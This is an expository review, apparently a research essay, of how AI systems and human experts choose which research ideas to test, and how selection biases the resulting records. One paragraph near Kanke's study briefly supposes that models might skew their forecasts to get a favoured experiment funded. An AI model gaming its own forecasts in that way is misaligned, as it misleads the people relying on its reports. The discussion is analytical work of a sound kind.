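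These data partly reflect editors' rejections, because a paper that a top journal rejects may later appear in a lower-tier journal. They don't include papers that no journal accepted or studies that nobody carried out.

### Researchers' preferences as labels

A developer can label ideas without running experiments by asking experts to judge them. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research. Ten AI safety researchers scored proposals from 1 to 5, with four scoring each one. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart.

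Researchers often disagreed. Before the discussions, one researcher's preference matched those of colleagues outside the discussion pair only 53% of the time. Preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion matched 68% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that agreement on the final 92 pairs is 77%. The best language model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about 10 points. Chance could explain the results of almost all the other models.

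These labels record what experienced researchers would choose, so a model would lose marks for a different choice even if that choice were better. Trehan and Chopra's test has the same limitation because it uses the next step that a paper's authors recommended.

In recordings of the discussions, about 23% of the researchers' disagreements came from different untested beliefs about facts, such as how well a technique would generalize. An experiment could settle some of these, but the labels would still record only the researchers' opinions. The final selection also favors pairs where one option was clearly preferred, so it leaves out many choices the researchers were unsure about, where a trial might teach them most.

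Of the pairs, 74 compare proposals for different research questions and 18 compare proposals for the same question. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18. Baig and colleagues found that models put too much weight on how directly a proposal answered the question, and that removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy on the 18 pairs by 17 points. The sample is tiny, but a lab comparing several methods for one goal faces the same kind of choice.

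### Events that resolve on their own

Turtel and colleagues used news questions whose answers don't depend on anyone's taste. A separate language model looked up the answers in later news without seeing the forecasts. A forecaster trained on such questions learns to predict what will happen, but in research, what happens depends on what people try.

Suppose a question asks whether anyone will publish a result by the end of next year in which a given optimizer beats AdamW by 20%. If nobody tries the optimizer, the answer is no. Optimizer A has a 0.9 chance that someone tries it and a 0.3 chance of working if they do. Optimizer B has a 0.1 chance that someone tries it and a 0.6 chance of working. If researchers publish every success, the chances of a "yes" are

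0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 for A and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for B.

A proper scoring rule rewards a model for giving these forecasts, which rank A far above B even though B is twice as likely to work if tried. Asking whether each optimizer will succeed if someone tries it would elicit 0.3 for A and 0.6 for B, but nine in ten questions about optimizers like B would be void because nobody tries the optimizer.

Turtel and colleagues avoided this difficulty by choosing events that were certain to resolve.

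The available labels therefore teach different things:

| Data | Source of the label | What the data leave out | What a model learns to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 system | Benchmark results within a paper | Ideas without published results | What works, among published ideas |
| Mule and colleagues | Leaderboard scores | Ideas without published results, and close contests | What works, among published ideas |
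| Tong and colleagues | Citations | Ideas that never became papers | What gets noticed |
| Gong and colleagues | Journal tier | Ideas that no journal published | What editors choose |
| Trehan and Chopra | Next step recommended in a paper | Steps that no paper suggested | What authors would choose |
| Baig and colleagues | Researchers' scores | Pairs without a confident, clear preference | What researchers would choose |
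| Turtel and colleagues | Later news | Questions without a clear answer | What happens, which for research includes what gets tried |

### When the model decides what to test

Both Mule and colleagues and the developers of the GPT-4.1 system suggest using their models to select ideas before running experiments. Even a moderately accurate model could help. Suppose a lab holds a knockout tournament among eight ideas, with the model picking the winner of each match. The best idea has to win three matches. If the model is right 77% of the time, the probability of this is 0.77³, or about 46%. At 63.6% accuracy, it is about 26%, and with random picks it is 12.5%.

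The lab would still discard its best idea more than half the time, and it would not find out, because it would test only the selected idea. Mule and colleagues say they have not yet done enough experiments to measure how well their model would work in such a process.

The lab could train the next version of the model on the trials it does run. As with the learner that never tried method B, those trials would correct the model about ideas it had overrated but not about those it had underrated. The published literature has a similar bias, but it combines the choices of thousands of teams with different tastes, and one team may try what another rejects. If many labs used the same model to select ideas, they would tend to reject the same ones, and fewer of those would ever be tested.

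## Experiments that carried out ideas whatever their ranking

A lab has to carry out some of its rejected ideas to learn how good they were. A few recent studies have done this on a small scale. In one, researchers worked on ideas chosen at random. In others, AI agents carried out every idea on the list, including the lowest-ranked ones.

### Ideas assigned by lot

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each carry out one idea for improving a language model's answers by changing its prompts. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet the other 24. Participants named the topics they knew, such as coding or safety, and received a random idea from those topics, so nobody could pick the most promising one. They didn't know whether a person or the AI agent had written it. Each spent about 103 hours on the project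 and wrote a short paper.

Expert reviewers had scored the same ideas on a scale from 1 to 10 for an earlier study. A new group of 58 reviewers scored the finished projects, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Average score | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
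| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The human ideas also ended with higher average scores, but with only 43 projects that difference could be due to chance. The difference was significant on most measures when Si and colleagues counted all 181 reviews separately, but reviews of the same project are not independent.

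A funder that chose by expected effectiveness would have backed the AI ideas, seen their scores fall from 6.00 to 4.13, and concluded that its reviewers were too optimistic by about 1.9 points. If it had lowered its forecasts for the human ideas by the same amount, it would have expected them to score 2.95 and kept choosing AI ideas. The human ideas actually scored 4.78, but the funder would not have learned this because it had not funded them.

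The reviewers were also poor at predicting which ideas of each kind would do best. The correlation between expected and actual effectiveness was 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ideas. For excitement, it was −0.32 for AI ideas and 0.21 for human ideas, so the AI ideas rated more exciting on paper tended to be rated less exciting once carried out. No funder had removed the low-scoring ideas, so missing results can't explain these weak correlations, as they could in the NIH records.

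The samples are too small to show that reviewers have no skill. The 95% confidence interval for effectiveness runs from about −0.25 to 0.54 for the AI ideas and from −0.44 to 0.47 for the human ones. Each project also had only one team member and four or five reviewers, so the final scores partly reflect the participant's ability and the reviewers' tastes. (It is hard to compare these reviewers with the trained model that picked the winner in 63.6% of pairs of unpublished ideas, because that model judged each idea against its baseline.)

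Some of the disappointment comes from how the first reviewers interpreted the question. One wrote that an idea would make a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". This reviewer was forecasting how good the paper would be if someone carried out the idea and it worked, whereas a funder needs a forecast that also allows for the idea failing when carried out. The second group of reviewers could see the results, and also criticized missing baselines, badly chosen measures and high computing requirements, which the first group had rarely mentioned.

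Participants could change the details of an experiment but not the proposed method. They made about three changes per idea, such as choosing a newer model or a more suitable dataset. For six of the AI ideas, they used automatic scoring instead of the proposed evaluation by human judges, which removed part of what had made at least one of those ideas attractive. Leaving out all six did not change the main conclusions.

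Random assignment keeps the comparison fair only if people finish what they are assigned. Of the study's 66 initial participants, 23 (35%) dropped out. One left because the idea was too vague to carry out, and the others gave personal reasons. If some of them would have persisted with a more promising idea, the finished projects are better than the full set of assigned projects. For any yes-or-no result, such as whether a method beat its baseline, the worst-case bounds would be 35 percentage points apart.

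The ideas also covered a narrow range. All of them concerned prompting and were designed to take no more than three months. The study therefore has no results for ideas that require training a large model, collecting a lot of data or working for a year before anything succeeds.

### Running the last choices too

Kanke avoided dropouts by giving the work to AI agents. Each of the six models worked on the seven papers once alone and once as a team, and proposed five experiments each time. For each experiment, it specified an event in advance, such as one method beating another by 5 percentage points, and then gave its probability. It also ranked the five experiments by how worth pursuing they were. Separate agents attempted all 415 experiments and obtained results for 412.

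The models' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.192, where lower is better. That is a fifth lower than the 0.240 from forecasting, for every experiment, the success rate observed on the other six papers.

Part of that improvement may come from knowing how strict each model's tests were. GPT-6 Astra's events occurred 20% of the time and those of Claude Fable 5.1 occurred 55% of the time. Astra usually required the bound of a confidence interval to pass the threshold, while Fable usually required only the measured value to pass it. A forecaster who knew each model's success rate, and nothing about the individual experiments, would have scored about 0.218. That would account for nearly half of the improvement. (This forecaster has the benefit of hindsight, because the rates come from the same experiments.)

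A model working alone could search related papers and the original paper's code before making its forecasts. In a team, the members who drafted the experiments could do the same, but the member who made the forecasts could not. This research did not clearly improve the forecasts. Kanke gave a fresh copy of the same model only the original paper and the five descriptions, and it forecast about as well. The average forecast of all six models scored 0.179, better than the proposers' forecasts. If this holds for larger projects, a lab could get its forecasts from outsiders who have no stake in which proposal goes ahead.

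Because every experiment ran, the study can show what a record of favorites would have left out:

| Experiments | How often the specified event occurred |
|---|---|
| Ranked first | 47% |
| Ranked last | 29% |
| All | 37% |

A lab that ran only the first choice from each set would have seen a success rate of 47%. If it assumed the same rate for all 415 experiments, it would have expected about 195 successes, but only a little over 150 succeeded. Picking at random from each set would have given a success rate of 37%.

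The gap could arise even if the models ranked well, because they tended to put first the experiments that were likely to come out as specified. A better forecaster who ranked this way would have produced an even wider gap, so a chooser's skill can make its record a worse guide to the options it rejects. With only 83 sets of proposals, the 18-point gap between first and last choices has a margin of error of about 15 points, and more if experiments on the same paper tended to succeed or fail together.

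The models were less successful at picking the most valuable experiment. Three AI auditors ranked the experiments in each set after seeing the results, and their favorite was the model's first choice 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. Taking the experiment that the model wrote down first would have worked about as well as using the model's choice, which did better by 3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −8 to 15).

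The models tended to write obvious experiments first. Kanke had the models list follow-up experiments that came to mind from reading the paper alone. Of the experiments written first, 61% appeared on one of these lists, compared with 35% of those written fifth. The models then ranked their proposals largely in the order they had written them. When they judged one another's proposals, they picked experiments that were new and not obvious less often than expected by chance.

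A lab that used such a judge to choose its experiments would tend to drop the less obvious ones. If it also graded experiments by whether the specified event occurred, the few less obvious ones it ran would look worse than they were. They were at least as likely as the others to be sound, valuable and new, but their events occurred less often. Half of all the sound experiments whose event did not occur still gave clear evidence about the hypothesis, mostly against it.

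AI models made all the quality judgments in this study. Two of the three auditors were also among the six models tested, and the auditors gave higher ranks to experiments whose event had occurred. They often disagreed about whether an experiment had followed its plan. In one check, they caught 8 of 10 errors that another model had planted. The 47%, 37% and 29% are more reliable than the 38%, because a program reran each experiment's code on a new machine to determine whether its event had occurred. An error in the code could still have produced the wrong answer.

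The models also knew that all five experiments would run however they ranked them. Running all five makes the record complete, but it removes any reason to influence the choice, so the study can't show whether the models would have skewed their forecasts to get a favorite funded. Kanke suggests that a model might think harder about a ranking that determined which experiments ran, and proposes a further study in which each model divides a fixed budget among its own experiments.

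### When every proposal runs but the proposals narrow

Running every proposal is most useful if the results can improve the next batch. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for this. A language model proposes ideas in ordinary language. A program then uses a model to write the code changes, finds free graphics processors (GPUs), runs the experiments in parallel and returns a score for each idea.

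They tried it on two problems. One was to speed up the training of a small language model with 124 million parameters. The other was to improve on GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, in teaching a larger model to solve math problems.

In the first approach, the model saw the results of earlier ideas before proposing new ones. In each round, some proposals were variations on ideas that had beaten the baseline, and the rest were meant to be completely new. The share of completely new ideas started at half and fell over time. Within ten rounds, the best idea raised accuracy on the mathematics problems from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% that the best student in a Stanford course achieved. On the other problem, the best idea cut training time from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, although human experts had already reduced it to 2.1 minutes.

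The 69.4% is probably a little too high because of the winner's curse. It was the best score among 500 ideas on one set of test problems, and each idea's score was the highest accuracy it reached at any point in training. The training time is more reliable because the researchers reran the winning idea.

Most of the value came from a few unusual ideas. On the mathematics problems, changes to the algorithm averaged below the baseline, with accuracy between 44.5% and 46.5% depending on which model proposed them. The best such change from each model reached between 60.0% and 67.4%. A lab that judged algorithmic changes by their average would have stopped trying them.

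In the second approach, Si, Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 30-billion-parameter model to propose better ideas. Each idea's score was its reward, and an idea whose code failed to run got zero. On the mathematics problems, the average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds, but the best result in each round did not improve. The proposals also became much more alike. On the training-speed problem, 51 of the first 128 proposals used one of two simple changes, and after 68 rounds, 119 of 128 did.

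A small example shows how a higher average can go with a less useful set of ideas. Suppose a simple idea runs 95% of the time and then scores 0.50. An ambitious one runs only half the time, and when it does run it has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring 0.65 and otherwise scores 0.45. Their average rewards are

0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475 and 0.5 × (0.05 × 0.65 + 0.95 × 0.45) = 0.23.

Training for average reward will push the model toward the simple idea. But a batch of 256 simple ideas never produces a result above 0.50. If the model made 26 of the 256 proposals ambitious, the average reward would fall from 0.475 to about 0.45, and the batch would have a 48% chance of containing a result of 0.65.

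Giving zero to ideas that fail to run makes the problem worse, because it treats a missing result as a bad one. Whether an idea runs depends partly on which model writes the code. On the mathematics problems, 84% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's ideas produced a result when Sonnet wrote the code, but only 42% did when GPT-5 wrote it. In the reinforcement learning experiments, ideas that came from longer reasoning ran less often, and the model soon learned to reason less. Si, Yang and colleagues suspect that longer reasoning led to more complex ideas. If so, the model was learning to avoid ideas that its coding program couldn't implement, whatever their merit.

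The researchers tried to keep the proposals varied by showing the model its earlier ideas, rewarding longer reasoning and penalizing similarity. None of these methods gave a clear gain in the first rounds, so they stopped the trials early.

A system that runs everything it proposes can therefore still lock itself into a few directions. Nobody proposes the rejected ideas, so they don't appear even at the bottom of a list, where a lottery might pick them.

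This kind of narrowing can be present before any training on results. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) used five language models and five idea-generation systems to produce 219,655 research ideas from published papers. They used a standard language-processing tool to measure how far apart texts were in meaning. AI ideas within a research area were 0.554 apart on average, compared with 0.599 for human papers in the same area. The AI ideas were also closer to the papers they started from (0.322) than later human research was (0.410), although all the systems had instructions to be original.

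Using several models makes the ideas only a little more varied. The average distance between ideas from different models was 0.570, still below the figure for human papers. In an extreme case that Kanke saw on one paper, the four larger models all wrote down the same experiment first, both alone and as teams.

Nobody carried out the ideas in Tang and Yang's study, so it can't show whether the missing ones would have worked. A narrow set of ideas could be sensible if most unusual ideas are bad. Four of the five models were also fairly small, with 35 billion parameters or fewer, but the fifth, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, produced the least varied ideas.

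### Testing every direction only in a pilot

Testing every idea at full scale soon becomes too expensive, so some systems use small trials to decide which ideas get large ones. The automated research system in *EviGraph* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) generates hypotheses, groups similar ones into directions and runs small pilot experiments for each direction. It then keeps the direction with the best support from the pilots and tests only that direction's hypotheses at full scale.

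Each direction gets at least some evidence, which is better than ranking them on paper. But the system can't measure how often its pilots are wrong. Suppose one of two directions would work at full scale and the other would not, and each pilot is right two times in three. If the system breaks ties at random, it will keep the better direction two times in three. In the remaining third of cases, the full-scale run will fail, and its result won't show that the other direction would have succeeded.

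Ren and colleagues built the system mainly to stop AI agents from making claims that their experiments don't support. On 25 machine learning topics and 20 broader tasks, it did better overall than two rival systems, and it raised the share of supported claims from 27% to about 38%. Those measures concern the directions that the system kept, so a paper's claims could all be supported even if the system had dropped a much better direction after an unlucky pilot.

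The system also saves completed projects to guide later ones. Ren and colleagues describe the saved record as starting from the hypotheses that survived the pilots, along with their full-scale results. It would therefore include what happened to the chosen direction but probably little about the others.

### Scoring the final result

*TasteVal* measures how far a sequence of choices gets rather than whether each choice was right. An AI model or a human expert works on a fixed problem, such as training a language model on limited data, and decides which experiments to run. A separate AI agent writes the code. Each participant has 40 hours of computing on one high-end GPU, and the test scores only the best solution they submit.

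The experiments a model skips don't need separate scores, because if skipping one was a mistake, the final result will be worse than it could have been. The main measure is how much computing a model needs to match the best human attempt on each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, reaching the same results 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

This method can detect a mistake only if somebody else avoids it. Suppose one unusual experiment would have doubled the score on a problem, but neither the model nor any expert thought it was worth trying. The model would look as good as the experts, and nobody would learn about the missed opportunity. This is a real possibility, because Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' solutions and found none that used a truly new component, and neither did any of the human experts' solutions. Jaffe and Sherburn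 recruited 24 experts for eight problems, so on many problems only two or three people had a chance to find a better approach.

*TasteVal* also tested how well models could predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from earlier attempts, given the results of the experiments that came before each one. The best models closed about half the gap between a naive forecast, which repeats the last score, and the estimated limit that random variation sets on accuracy. As is usual in such tests, this one included only experiments that a researcher had chosen to run and that had produced a score, so it can't show how well the models would judge experiments that researchers passed over.

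An advantage of small fixed problems is that the same researcher can start again, whereas a lab that has spent two years on a direction sees only the path it took. Each model attempted each problem six times, so the results show several paths it might have taken from the same starting point.

### The cost of running every branch

These studies were possible because each trial was fairly cheap:

| Study | One trial | Approximate cost |
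|---|---|---|
| Kanke | An experiment of up to 45 minutes on one GPU | $3 to $5 |
| Si, Yang and colleagues | A 25-minute training run on eight GPUs | $8 for the GPUs |
| *TasteVal*, Claude Opus 5.5 | Up to 40 hours of computing on one GPU | $282 |
| Si, Hashimoto and Yang | About 103 hours of a researcher's time | $2,660 in pay |
| *TasteVal*, human expert | Up to 40 hours of computing on one GPU | $9,123 |

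(The $8 assumes $2.50 an hour for each GPU, the price that *TasteVal* uses. The $2,660 is $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, and leaves out computing and reviews.)

Proposing and running all 415 of Kanke's experiments cost roughly $1,600, not counting the judges. The 43 projects by human researchers cost about $114,000 in pay alone. Even cheap trials become expensive when a system learns from thousands of them. Reinforcement learning on the training-speed problem used 128 ideas per round for 68 rounds, which comes to about $70,000 at $8 per idea.

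A direction that needs three researchers for two years would cost about $1.4 million in labor, at 2,000 hours a year each and the $119 an hour that *TasteVal* allows for its experts. A lab with ten such directions would need more than $14 million and 30 researchers to try them all.

AI agents could reduce this cost a great deal, since Claude Opus 5.5 cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt as a human expert, but they don't make the experiments cheaper to run. Up to $100 of the $282 was for the GPU, and at the same hourly price, a direction that needs 100,000 GPU-hours would cost $250,000 even if the agents were free. Running many directions in parallel also doesn't speed up a direction in which each step depends on the one before.

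### From short experiments to long projects

All of the studies found that a record of chosen ideas can mislead, but their numbers may not apply to research that takes years. The gap between 47% and 37%, for instance, comes from 45-minute experiments with one clear threshold each. The gap could be wider for larger projects, because a lab gathers more evidence before it commits, or narrower, because long projects are hard to predict.

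A result can also change with scale, as it did for the optimizers that competed with AdamW. Si, Yang and colleagues warn that their best ideas may not work as well in larger training runs or on other data. Even someone who tried every idea on a small model could choose the wrong one to scale up.

Si and colleagues did not let participants change the core of an idea, because they wanted to test the idea as written. But a team that spends two years on a direction will usually change its method when the first version fails. For that team, "Method B works" means that at least one of many versions works, and some of those versions depend on what the team learns along the way. If each version had an independent 10% chance of working, testing only one in a short study would usually suggest that B fails, while a team with time for ten would have a 65% chance of finding one that works.

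Short experiments also tend to have an agreed measure of success, which long projects often lack. Jaffe and Sherburn tested the effect of lacking one by hiding the scoring method on four of their problems, so that models had to work out whether they were making progress. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four problems, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts in this comparison had also been able to use the scores.

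The direct evidence about longer work by AI agents comes from only two cases. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents spent hundreds of GPU-hours on questions from real research papers. They produced a few minor findings that interested the papers' authors but did not really answer the questions, partly because they committed too quickly to unpromising approaches. The researchers had seen this in earlier trials and had told the agents to explore for 48 hours before writing anything up, although another agent could cut this period short. A 45-minute experiment can't reveal this weakness because it leaves no time to change course.

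To find out whether short trials predict long ones, a lab has to take some of the ideas that failed the short trial to full scale. Suppose a lab tries 20 directions in small experiments and five do well. It pursues those five for two years each, and two of them work, a success rate of 40%. The small experiments were useless as a guide if six of the other 15 would also have worked, since that is the same success rate, and an excellent guide if none would have. The lab's record is the same either way, because it never pursued those 15.

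Pursuing three of the 15 would cost more than $4 million, at $1.4 million each. Even if the small experiments were useless, all three would fail about one time in five, and the lab would wrongly take that as a sign that it could trust its small experiments.
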